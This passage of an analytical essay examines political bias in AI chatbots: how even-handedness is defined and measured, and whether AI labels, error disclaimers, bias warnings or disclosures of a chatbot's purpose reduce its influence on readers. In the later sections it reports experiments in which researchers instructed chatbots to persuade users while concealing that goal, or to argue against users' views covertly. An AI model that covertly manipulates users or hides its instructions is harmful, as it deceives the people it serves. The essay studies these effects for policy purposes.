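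Stray's own definition comes from Wikipedia, whose editors aim for articles that all the main parties to a dispute would accept as a fair account of their views. To apply it to an AI, researchers survey people on each side and ask whether an answer fairly represents their view, among others. They then look for "maximum equal approval", which Stray and colleagues later expressed as a formula.

Two people who disagree completely about the minimum wage can still agree that a text has stated both their cases properly, so nobody has to find the middle of the political spectrum to write an even-handed answer. Stray bases his definition on the equal dignity of the people who hold the opinions, not on the opinions being equally good. He accepts that a balanced answer may persuade its readers if one side has better arguments. On some subjects, even the best answer may score low. He guesses that on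 whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, it might win just 20% approval from each side.

This means researchers can test whether a neutral answer exists, and Stray and colleagues did so in 2026 with 7,434 Americans. Each participant read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it, and rated how much they approved of it. The table gives the average ratings over 20 issues, on a scale from 0 to 1.

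| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, told to be balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answers raised conservative approval by 0.08 and lowered liberal approval by only 0.03, which closed nearly all of GPT's gap. They were the best answer by the study's definition on 60% of the issues, and no other kind was best on more than 15%. As in the Stanford study, GPT needed only an instruction to produce them.

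People liked answers from their own side somewhat better, which counts against Hall's more optimistic reading. Switching to a balanced answer lowered approval by less than 10% on average, but by 26% among conservatives on abortion. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers objected that there weren't two sides to consider.

As that complaint suggests, the weakest part of the definition is that somebody must decide who counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people, and thinks researchers may be able to handle only three to five groups per question. He admits that someone could manipulate the choice, for instance by flooding a model's training data to make a fringe view look popular. Every side could also approve of an inaccurate answer. Stray expects each side to reject an answer that omits important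 evidence, but the 2026 experiment didn't test this on factual disputes because it used questions about values.

So the definition still requires political judgement, but it answers the charge of incoherence, at least for disputes where people broadly agree on who the sides are.

### Does a good average protect the next reader?

Defenders of labels can reply that a model's average even-handedness doesn't guarantee that its next answer will be balanced. Anthropic concedes in a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no model from any provider is "fully politically balanced in every reply".

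Averages of political lean are particularly unreliable because opposite leans can cancel out, as Grok's do in the table above. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by counting bias in either direction as a failure, but their averages can still obscure where the failures occur. OpenAI found most of its bias in answers to charged questions, and Stray and colleagues found that approval also fell on charged questions. Angry users are therefore more likely to get a biased answer than the overall score suggests.

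This part of the reply is correct, but it does little to support labelling. A developer who can find the one bad answer in a hundred can rewrite it, while a general disclaimer would also appear on the other ninety-nine.

The labelling side has a better point about who designs the tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 stays close to objective on ordinary questions, but the same model came fifth out of six in Anthropic's test. Graders can differ even under identical instructions. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the Claude grader failed some pairs because one side's answer was clearer or more persuasive, while the GPT-5 grader apparently gave that difference less weight. Hall objects to companies grading themselves at all. He reports that AI graders often disagree with the public about which answers are slanted, and he doubts that people will trust a company's rating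 of its own product.

Two outside tests from October 2026 show how much the results depend on a test's design. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced, and only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. The research studio Convovo instead ordered models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 American midterm races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%.

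OpenAI objected that Convovo had used its developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The question also rules out a balanced answer, and few people seem to ask it. Anthropic found requests about whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American Claude conversations. The test is therefore a poor measure of ordinary answers, but it suggests that a model can write balanced text and still have a strong underlying preference that a single sentence from the user can bring out. A directional label would give that user useful information.

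The objection about test design holds against any company that presents its own score as proof of neutrality. It is weaker against tests that rely on the public's ratings. A developer can also publish its test materials for others to check, as Anthropic did with its questions and grading instructions.

Even-handed training also has a limit that test scores don't measure. Anthropic's standards of balance apply on its own platforms, but businesses that build products on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A campaign group could give its supporters a chatbot that argues the group's case, however balanced Claude is by default. The group wouldn't want even-handed answers, so a notice that the chatbot takes the group's side may be the only protection its users get.

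## Do general disclaimers and AI-generated labels change what readers believe?

Experiments so far suggest that general notices, which warn that an AI can make mistakes or disclose that an AI wrote the text, rarely change what readers believe. Most of the notices people see are of this kind. A company can easily put them beside any answer because nobody has to work out which way the answer leans.

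### The notices in use

In March 2025, the footnote in ChatGPT's window read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Always check important information" (Henestrosa, 2025, *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, dissertation, University of Tübingen). Google's Gemini has a similar footer (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*). The footer stays the same whatever the user asks.

Warnings within AI answers have become rare, at least in medicine. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that put 500 health questions to models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers. In 2025, about 1% of the models' outputs included a warning that the model wasn't qualified to give medical guidance.

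The European Union now requires some notices by law. Article 50 of its AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that it applies regardless of a system's risk level. The table follows the outline in Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

| Part of Article 50 | What it covers | In force since |
|---|---|---|
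| 50(1) | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Machine-readable marks on synthetic content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| 50(3) | Systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(4) | Disclosing deepfakes, and AI-generated text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

According to *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions* (Montti, 2026), any of four exemptions may free publishers from the labelling duty. The European Commission has also issued guidelines and endorsed a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to comply (Net Influencer, *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*).

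Article 50 concerns whether AI produced a text, not whether the text is slanted. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT learns nothing from being told that it is an AI. The disclosure is more informative when AI text circulates on its own, such as in an article or a social media post, because readers may otherwise assume that a person wrote it.

### Policy messages with and without an AI label

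In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested AI labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a message supporting each of four policy proposals, on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. They corrected only factual errors, so the messages were one-sided but not false.

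Each participant rated their support for one proposal from 0 to 100, read the message about it, and rated their support again. One group saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, another saw a label attributing it to a human policy expert, and a third saw no label.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Most people believed the labels, with 94.6% of the AI-label group thinking an AI was the author and 89.3% of the human-label group thinking a human was. Support rose 0.11 points more in the AI-label group than in the unlabelled group, and 1.04 points less than in the human-label group, but neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was, how confident they were in their own view, or whether they would share the message.

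The AI label could have reduced the shift in readers' views by up to about 18%, though the reduction may well be zero. The 95% confidence interval for the label, compared with no label, runs from 1.73 points less movement to 1.96 points more, against a shift of 9.74 points. The true upper limit could be a little higher, because the experiment had no group that read nothing, and some of the 9.74 points may be drift between the two ratings.

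The flattering label "Expert AI model" may have helped the AI, and a plain "An AI wrote this text" might have made people slightly more wary. The unlabelled group also wasn't a perfect comparison, since 31% of them had guessed that an AI was the author. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects on which few people have firm opinions, which gave the labels a good chance of making a difference.

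Older participants were an exception. Text labelled as AI-generated persuaded them about three points less than text labelled as written by a human expert. Because this compares two labels, it doesn't show that adding an AI label to unlabelled text would make it less persuasive to them.

Other studies have found that labels matter more. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, cite a study by Teigen and colleagues in which an AI label made political arguments less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues list earlier work in which people rated news, health messages and appeals for donations lower when they thought an AI had produced them. But readers can think less of an author and still accept the argument. GPT-4o's messages relied on evidence and logic, and Gallegos and colleagues suspect that readers find such messages credible whoever wrote them. They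 expect a label to matter more if AI messages become more personal and human-sounding.

They also note that AI labels have other uses, such as helping people choose what to read, so their result is evidence only against using labels as a defence against persuasion.

### Tests of the "can make mistakes" notice

Unlike a label saying AI wrote the text, a warning about mistakes gives readers a reason to doubt it. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis for each case. They then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. Only some of them saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

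Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it. The trial is useful for judging bias labels because the feedback argued one side of a question that had a good case on both, and because it measured a decision instead of an opinion about the AI. But ChatGPT had little influence on these students even without the notice, so the notice had little to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds of changing a diagnosis. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

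Henestrosa's dissertation includes three experiments run with Joachim Kimmerle and published as "Always Check Important Information!". In the last, from August 2024, 512 German-speaking adults read a short article by GPT-4 about social media and mental health. Before reading, they saw no notice, a basic description of the technology, or a notice about its strengths, its limitations or both. People who saw the basic description gave much the same ratings as people who saw no notice. Even the notice about limitations, which included the point that language models have no real understanding, didn't make the article seem less credible.

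In an earlier experiment in the series, run in July 2022, 409 Americans read an article about the harm done by fat-shaming. Some of them first read a warning about the risks and biases of AI-written text. The article seems to have reduced prejudice against fat people, and the warning did not consistently change the size of the effect. When the byline named only an AI, scores on a five-point prejudice scale fell by 0.25 after a basic notice and by 0.19 after the bias warning. When the byline added that a human had checked and revised the text, scores fell by 0.17 after the basic notice and by 0.24 after the warning. Some participants may have given the answers they thought they should, but that would apply with or without a warning.

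In the 2024 experiment, 154 of the 665 people who had passed the other checks failed a question about what the notice said, asked straight after they saw it. Henestrosa left them out of the analysis, so the null results come from people who had read the notice and remembered it. Ordinary users, who aren't tested on the notice, probably pay less attention to it.

### Can a disclaimer make an AI seem more honest?

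In *The Transparency Trap* (August 2026), Todkar argues that AI disclaimers can backfire because some readers see them as a sign of honesty. In this exploratory study, 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold type or in a banner at the top. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted each text, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion.

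The average influence rating was 3.24 for the AI texts, almost the same as for finance (3.27) and medicine (3.23), but texts with no disclaimer scored 3.12 on the same question. Readers can't be influenced by a disclaimer they never saw, so the question must have measured something else, perhaps general caution or a habit of choosing the middle of the scale. The 3.24 is therefore a nearly worthless measure of what disclaimers do.

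The evidence for the honesty effect is a set of written comments. One participant, for instance, felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. People may well react this way, but comments can't show how common the reaction is or whether it outweighs the caution that the disclaimer produces in others. Todkar doesn't report a comparison of trust in the same AI texts with and without the disclaimer, which would be needed to show that it backfires. Trust in the AI texts averaged 3.84, above the middle of the scale, but that average doesn't show whether the disclaimer raised or lowered trust. The sample was also small, mostly male and highly educated.

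Henestrosa's experiments are better evidence on this point, and they show that a candid disclaimer can make an AI seem more credible, but not reliably. In 2024, readers rated the source as more credible after a notice about the technology's limitations. When an AI was the only named author, the average rating was 5.66 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.25 among readers who saw no notice. In 2022, however, a warning about risks and biases made an AI author seem less credible than a basic notice did.

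Todkar also reports signs of "banner blindness", where people stop noticing a warning they see all the time. This is based on influence scores of 3.11 for a banner above the AI texts and 3.12 for no disclaimer. A gap of 0.01 can't support that conclusion, especially as the study didn't track where people looked and each person read only about ten texts. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of ways to stop people relying too much on AI advice, describes a similar risk of "alarm fatigue", where people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. The idea is plausible, and the failed recall questions are consistent with it, but none of these experiments followed people who had seen the same footer for months.

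### Where the notices fail

In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, nearly everyone shown the AI label noticed and believed it, but the label didn't indicate the direction or size of any slant they should correct for.

The "can make mistakes" notice has a different problem, because it warns about errors and an answer can be slanted without containing any. Suppose a reader of the minimum-wage reply follows the footer's advice to check important information. They look up whether better-paid workers stay longer in their jobs, find the claim defensible, and trust the reply more than before, although checking the claims in an answer does little to reveal what it omits.

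Both notices also tend to repeat what readers already know. Most medical students probably knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that their trust in it was already too low for a warning to reduce it much further. Readers who do trust AI less after seeing a notice may benefit little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of the particular false claims they read.

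### Why more specific labels could do better

None of these experiments told readers which side a text favoured or what its author wanted them to believe, so the null results don't show that directional labels or intent disclosures are ineffective. They don't even rule out an effect from a fuller general disclaimer, such as the one Orchinik and Rand wrote about persuasion and manipulation.

There is some evidence that specific warnings work better than general ones. In their review of research on AI errors, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. However, those were factual errors, and people can't check for slant in the same way.

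Zhou and colleagues compared the standard footer with warnings that participants had to work through. Of their 500 American participants, 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat about health. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each explaining a risk of language models and giving an example of a bad answer. They had to wait five seconds at each card, rate its importance and say whether they already knew about the risk. Afterwards, their trust in AI for health information averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 in the footer group. Cards about risks specific to health reduced trust more than cards about general risks.

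This is a fairly large effect, but it is hard to know what caused it. The cards contained more information than the footer, and they forced people to pay attention, which no chatbot company is likely to do before every conversation. Everybody in the experiment saw the footer, the cards or both, so the results can't show whether the footer alone does anything. The people who saw the cards were no more confident about when to rely on an AI, and it was AI systems in general that they trusted less. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone believed the answers in the simulated chat any less.

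## Do readers discount an answer when told its slant or purpose?

Readers discount what they read when a notice states which side it favours or what somebody wants them to believe. Three experiments have tested such notices on search results, on a chatbot that corrected economic beliefs, and on a chatbot that campaigned for policies. The notices reduced the material's influence on readers by between 23% and 65%. General notices have mostly had far less effect.

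### Search results with a bias alert

The oldest of the three experiments concerns search engines, but it is the only one with a balanced version for comparison. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) tested 3,600 people, 86% of them in the United States, just before the British general election of May 2015. Participants read short neutral biographies of the prime minister, David Cameron, and his opponent, Ed Miliband, and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes researching the two men on a mock search engine and stated their choice again.

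Everybody could open the same 30 real web pages, 15 favouring each candidate, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages favouring Cameron first, another saw those favouring Miliband first, and a third saw pages that alternated between the two.

The researchers also varied the alert. Some participants saw none. Others saw a banner saying the ranking was biased and naming the candidate it favoured. The rest saw the banner and a mark beside each result showing which candidate that page favoured.

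To measure influence, the researchers counted the people in the two biased groups who would vote for the candidate their ranking favoured. If x people chose that candidate before searching and x′ people did so afterwards, the measure is

(x′ − x) ÷ x

Without an alert, votes for the favoured candidate rose from 392 to 545 among 800 people. The net gain of 153 votes equals 19% of the group. The 39.0% increase is relative to the original 392 votes and isn't the share of people who changed their minds.

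Percentages of this kind are easy to misread. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig quotes Epstein's public statement about an earlier study that "as many as 80% of voters in some demographic groups" can be shifted. If that 80% is a rise in a candidate's votes from an even split, about 40 voters in 100 shifted.

| Alert | Rise in votes for the favoured candidate | People who switched to that candidate | People who switched away |
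|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 182 of 800 | 29 of 800 |
| Banner | 22.1% | 120 of 800 | 32 of 800 |
| Banner and marked results | 13.8% | 102 of 800 | 50 of 800 |

The banner removed 1 − 22.1/39.0, or 43%, of the influence. The banner and marks together removed 65%.

Alternating the results worked better than either alert. About 21% of the people who saw alternating results still changed their vote, but 140 switched to Miliband and 117 to Cameron, so the changes nearly cancelled out. People could still learn something that changed their minds without the ranking pushing them all towards the same candidate.

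Compared with the alternating group, even readers who saw the most detailed alert corrected too little for the bias. With alternating results, about 11% of people switched to each candidate. With the most detailed alert, 13% switched to the favoured candidate and 6% switched away from him, so on average these readers ended up closer to him than a balanced ranking would have left them.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that some of the people who switched away were showing reactance. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced this idea in 1966 to describe how people move in the opposite direction when they feel their freedom to make up their own minds is under threat. But more people switched in each direction when the results alternated, even though they saw no warning. Readers who saw the detailed alert may instead have switched because they read more of the other side's pages.

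People who saw marked results spent more time on the 16th result, the first to favour the other candidate, and clicked on it more often. The banner alone didn't significantly change how people browsed. Epstein and colleagues attribute the extra benefit of the marks to these deeper searches.

A notice on a single chatbot answer can't do this, because the answer doesn't come with a list of opposing pages. A reader of the one-sided minimum-wage reply could ask the chatbot for the case against, but would have to think of it. The banner's 43% is therefore a better guide to what a directional label might achieve, though it may still be too high, because people who saw the banner could also open the opposing pages.

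### Noticing a bias without a warning

In this experiment, people who noticed the bias without an alert shifted further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't mention it. After the search, Epstein and colleagues asked whether anything about the results had bothered people, and looked for words such as "biased" or "slanted" in the replies. About 8% of people who saw no alert mentioned the bias. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 67.9% in this group, compared with 36.8% among the others who saw no alert.

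With the banner, the pattern reversed. Votes rose by 16.7% among people who mentioned the bias and by 23.6% among those who didn't. With marked results, the two groups hardly differed.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that, without a warning, people took the search engine's bias towards the candidate as evidence that he was good. The alert presented the same bias to them as a fault.

This is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the alerts. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the alerts, but not who noticed the bias. Someone who read the top results closely might both notice the slant and absorb more of the arguments. The group was also small, and the question didn't identify people who noticed the bias but weren't bothered by it.

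Even so, the finding is a reason not to rely on readers to spot slant on their own. A reader who notices that a chatbot keeps favouring a higher minimum wage may conclude that the evidence supports it.

A search engine probably sways real voters less than it swayed the participants in this experiment. The researchers used the most one-sided pages they could find and chose people who were unlikely to have strong views on the candidates. Each person searched only once, so the results don't show whether people would keep heeding an alert they saw every day.

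### Telling people that ChatGPT leans against their party

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison of Leiden University tested the effect of labelling a chatbot as biased in a particular direction. Their 2,144 American participants each believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1 over three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

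Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- The control group saw no information about bias.
- The undirected message said that no system can be perfectly neutral and advised people not to treat the answers as definitive on contested issues.
- The light message said that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed, and that its answers might do the same.
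- The strong message added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a photograph. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

The researchers measured agreement with the false claim on a scale from 0 to 4. Agreement fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 points after the light message and 0.86 points after the strong one. The light message therefore reduced persuasion by 23% (confidence interval 9% to 35%), and the strong message reduced it by 28% (16% to 40%).

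These figures may be slightly too low, because everyone began by agreeing with the false claim and some would probably have moved towards a milder answer anyway.

The strong message also made complete changes of mind less common. In the control group, 34.4% of people either stopped agreeing with the claim or switched to the opposing statement. Among people who had just read the strong message, which said the chatbot was biased against them, 22.1% still did so, a drop of about a third.

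The undirected message reduced the shift by only about 0.03 points, or 2%, which is well within the margin of error. This may be because readers need to know the direction of a bias, but the undirected message was also more reassuring. It said that the training data were diverse and that companies work to reduce bias. A blunter warning without a direction might have reduced the shift more.

### Did people correct for the slant or distrust the source?

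If a chatbot were labelled as left-leaning, an ideal reader would be more wary of its left-wing arguments than of its right-wing ones. The participants don't seem to have done this.

The warnings described ChatGPT in general, so they sometimes didn't match the argument it then made. A Republican who supported rent control might read that ChatGPT leaned left and then see it argue against rent control, which is not usually a left-wing position. The warnings still worked on people whose belief was unusual for their party. DiGiuseppe and Robison also told Democrats and Republicans opposite things about the same system, and found no significant difference in how well the warning worked on the two groups.

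People seem to have become more suspicious of the source as a whole, even when its arguments were sound, so the 28% doesn't measure how well readers can correct for a particular slant.

The researchers had another language model compare pairs of conversations and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who saw the strong message wrote more and argued back more, but they weren't noticeably more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as motivated reasoning, meaning that people looked harder for objections because the chatbot seemed to be on the other side.

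If so, a label may work much less well when the answer favours the reader's own side. The experiment can't test this because every directional message said the bias was against the participant.

The strong message also had a downside for the developer, because people who saw it trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general and were less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

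In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested an unusually complete disclosure of a chatbot's purpose on 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Each participant talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policy issues for two to six rounds. The researchers told the model to use facts and evidence to win support for a particular policy, and not to reveal this goal. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy.

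One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, which stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds, and a banner during the conversation. The third group's card also read, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and named the position the chatbot would argue for. It added that the chatbot had instructions not to admit this, quoted the instructions, and explained that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions. This group's banner also mentioned the instruction to change people's opinions.

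The model received no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it couldn't adapt its arguments.

| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 6.3 points |

The intent disclosure halved the shift, from 12.6 points to 6.3. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate the reduction at 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from 4.4 to 9.2, so the disclosure could have removed anywhere from about a third to nearly three-quarters of the shift.

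The AI label had no detectable effect, and the results rule out all but a small one. The label gave people little new information, because 98% of the group without a notice already knew that they were talking to an AI. Almost 30% of that group also wrongly remembered seeing a label.

About 79% of the people who saw the intent disclosure could recall it afterwards, compared with 98% for the simpler AI label. If the disclosure worked only on people who remembered it, its effect on them was about 8.6 points. More readers might take in a shorter disclosure, although it would tell them less.

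The average participant started at 50 on the scale, and the researchers assigned policies at random, so any drift towards the middle should roughly cancel out. That makes this a cleaner measure of the share removed than DiGiuseppe and Robison's.

### Persuasion knowledge

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain their result with the theory of persuasion knowledge, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about how others try to influence them, such as a shopper's understanding of sales tactics. People use it only when they recognise that somebody is trying to persuade them, and they then examine the arguments more critically.

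According to this theory, a disclosure helps only if it tells people something they hadn't already worked out. Most participants had worked out that the chatbot was an AI, but they were less sure that it was trying to persuade them. People who saw no notice rated their awareness of the persuasion attempt at about 4.6 on average on a seven-point scale, only a little above the middle. The intent disclosure raised this awareness by 0.71 points compared with the AI label.

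People who saw the disclosure also reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative. Anger was very low in every group. Reactance normally involves some irritation at being pushed, so these results suggest closer scrutiny more than resentment. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers asked about these reactions after people had given their final opinion.

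People might also have hidden how far the chatbot had persuaded them, because it is awkward to admit to a change of mind after reading that the chatbot was instructed to cause one. This could explain some of the reduction, but probably not all of it, because people also behaved differently during the conversation. About 15.5% of those who saw the intent disclosure wrote something like "I disagree" or "I'm not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. They also talked for slightly longer, so they weren't avoiding the arguments by leaving early.

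The disclosure was estimated to reduce persuasion on all 60 issues. The researchers had chosen issues on which an earlier study found chatbots persuasive, but the disclosure also worked on the half on which people were harder to persuade.

It is hard to say which part of the card caused the effect, because participants learned the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal all at once. The secrecy may have bothered people more than the persuasion. An operator who openly admitted to campaigning would have no reason to tell the chatbot to hide its goal, so the notice might be less alarming and less effective.

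An intent disclosure can also be wrong about a particular conversation. In five of the 1,500 conversations, the model declined to campaign and offered a neutral comparison instead. In three of those five, the person had just read that the model would try to change their opinion.

### Does the direction matter, or the motive?

The three experiments used different notices, so their results suggest which kinds of information matter most.

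| Experiment | What the notice told people | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | This ranking favours the named candidate | 43% |
| Epstein and colleagues | The same, with every result marked | 65% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | No AI is perfectly neutral | About 2% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT may lean against your party (light) | 23% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT may lean against your party (strong) | 28% |
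| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | You are talking to an AI | None |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This AI has instructions to make you support this policy | 50% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the experiments, which had different topics and participants and measured different things: a vote, a five-point rating of a false belief or a 100-point rating of a policy. Comparisons within each experiment are safer.

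A notice may not have to name a direction to work. Across two experiments by Orchinik and Rand with 3,208 Americans, a warning that AI can have motives of its own and can be "prompted" to persuade removed about 46% of the shift, although it named no direction. The other notices that worked all named one.

In one of their two experiments, Orchinik and Rand tested whether a warning works better when it states which way the AI will try to persuade people. Some of the 1,216 participants saw only the general warning before talking to Grok 4.5 about subjects such as gun sales or the federal minimum wage. Others also read that the AI had instructions to persuade them to agree, or to disagree, with a particular statement. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise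 to rule out a modest benefit.

A likely explanation is that people in a conversation can usually see which way the chatbot is arguing, but not whether somebody told it to argue that way. They therefore learn more from a warning about motives than from one about direction. On a search page, the direction is harder to see because the bias lies in the order of the links rather than in an open argument, so naming the favoured candidate is more informative there.

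This would also explain why DiGiuseppe and Robison's messages had less effect. The messages said that ChatGPT might favour one side "inadvertently" because of its training data, which gave people a reason to distrust the source but not to think that anyone was trying to influence them.

That is a problem for developers who want to label accidental slant, because they have no intent to persuade that they could disclose. The most effective warnings about chatbots told people that somebody could be, or was, trying to persuade them. An honest label for accidental slant would be more like DiGiuseppe and Robison's light message, which removed 23%.

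A warning about motives doesn't always work either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports on two experiments with 2,012 people, some of whom chatted with a shopping assistant. It concludes that an explicit warning about promoted products and a "Sponsored" label beside them were not enough to make the persuasion visible. The researchers suspect that people saw the label as a fact about the product and didn't connect it with the chatbot's arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card avoided this by describing what the chatbot itself would do.

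None of these experiments compared a labelled biased chatbot with a balanced one, so we can't tell whether the 6.3 points that remained after the intent disclosure were too many or too few. Only the search experiment included a balanced version, which did better than the labels.

### Should operators have to disclose their purpose?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that regulators should consider requiring operators to disclose a persuasive chatbot's purpose, in addition to the AI notice that Article 50 requires. Such a disclosure could mislead people because it depends on what the operator reports. They therefore want it to be binding and open to audit.

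Their results show why a voluntary system would probably fail. The disclosure halved the campaign's influence, made people think worse of its methods and led them to support stronger penalties against it. A campaign could avoid these effects by keeping quiet, so the operators with the most to hide would be the least likely to disclose.

Their model for a compulsory system is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which covers political advertising. It came into full application on 10 October 2025. According to Mondaq's *Transparency of political advertising rules now in force*, every political advert must come with:

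- a statement that it is a political advert
- the name of the sponsor and, where relevant, of whoever ultimately controls the sponsor
- the election, referendum or legislative process it relates to, if there is one
- a statement that the advertiser used targeting, if it did
- a transparency notice with further details.

The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* adds that the information must include the cost of the advert and, if the advertiser used targeting, the target audience.

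Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that the advertising regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but they want to apply its reasoning to them. Under Article 50, people learn what kind of thing they are dealing with, while under the advertising rules they learn who is trying to influence them. Information about who is trying to influence them is closer to what worked in the experiments.

The match isn't exact, because the card in the experiment quoted the chatbot's instructions, which have no equivalent in the advertising rules, and didn't name a sponsor. A notice that copied the advertising rules might therefore be more or less effective than the card. For some readers, the sponsor's name could be the most useful part, since it would tell them whether a trade union or an employers' association was behind an argument about the minimum wage.

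Purpose would be easier to audit than bias, because an inspector could compare the notice with the operator's written instructions to the model without deciding what a neutral answer looks like. But an operator could hide its purpose by training the model to favour one side instead of instructing it to. The inspector would then have to examine the answers themselves for slant, which is hard to measure.

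The advertising rules also provide for a public database of online political adverts, which will record who paid for each one, how much they spent and whether they used personal data for targeting. The European Commission launched a pilot version in October 2026. A similar archive of campaign chatbots and their instructions would let journalists and researchers look for false disclosures.

A field experiment offers some support for concentrating on open campaigning. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a chatbot that argued against people's views on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. It moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The paper concludes that a company that wanted much influence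 would have to persuade people openly, which is easier to regulate. A rule requiring operators to disclose their instructions would, in principle, also cover the stealthy chatbot, but it would be harder to enforce in that case.

Compulsory disclosure would also affect campaigns that most people approve of. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments and other institutions could use chatbots to inform the public and build support for their policies. An honest health agency would have to show the same kind of notice as a manipulative campaign, and might lose influence and goodwill as a result. Exempting good causes could prevent this, but someone would have to decide which causes are good.

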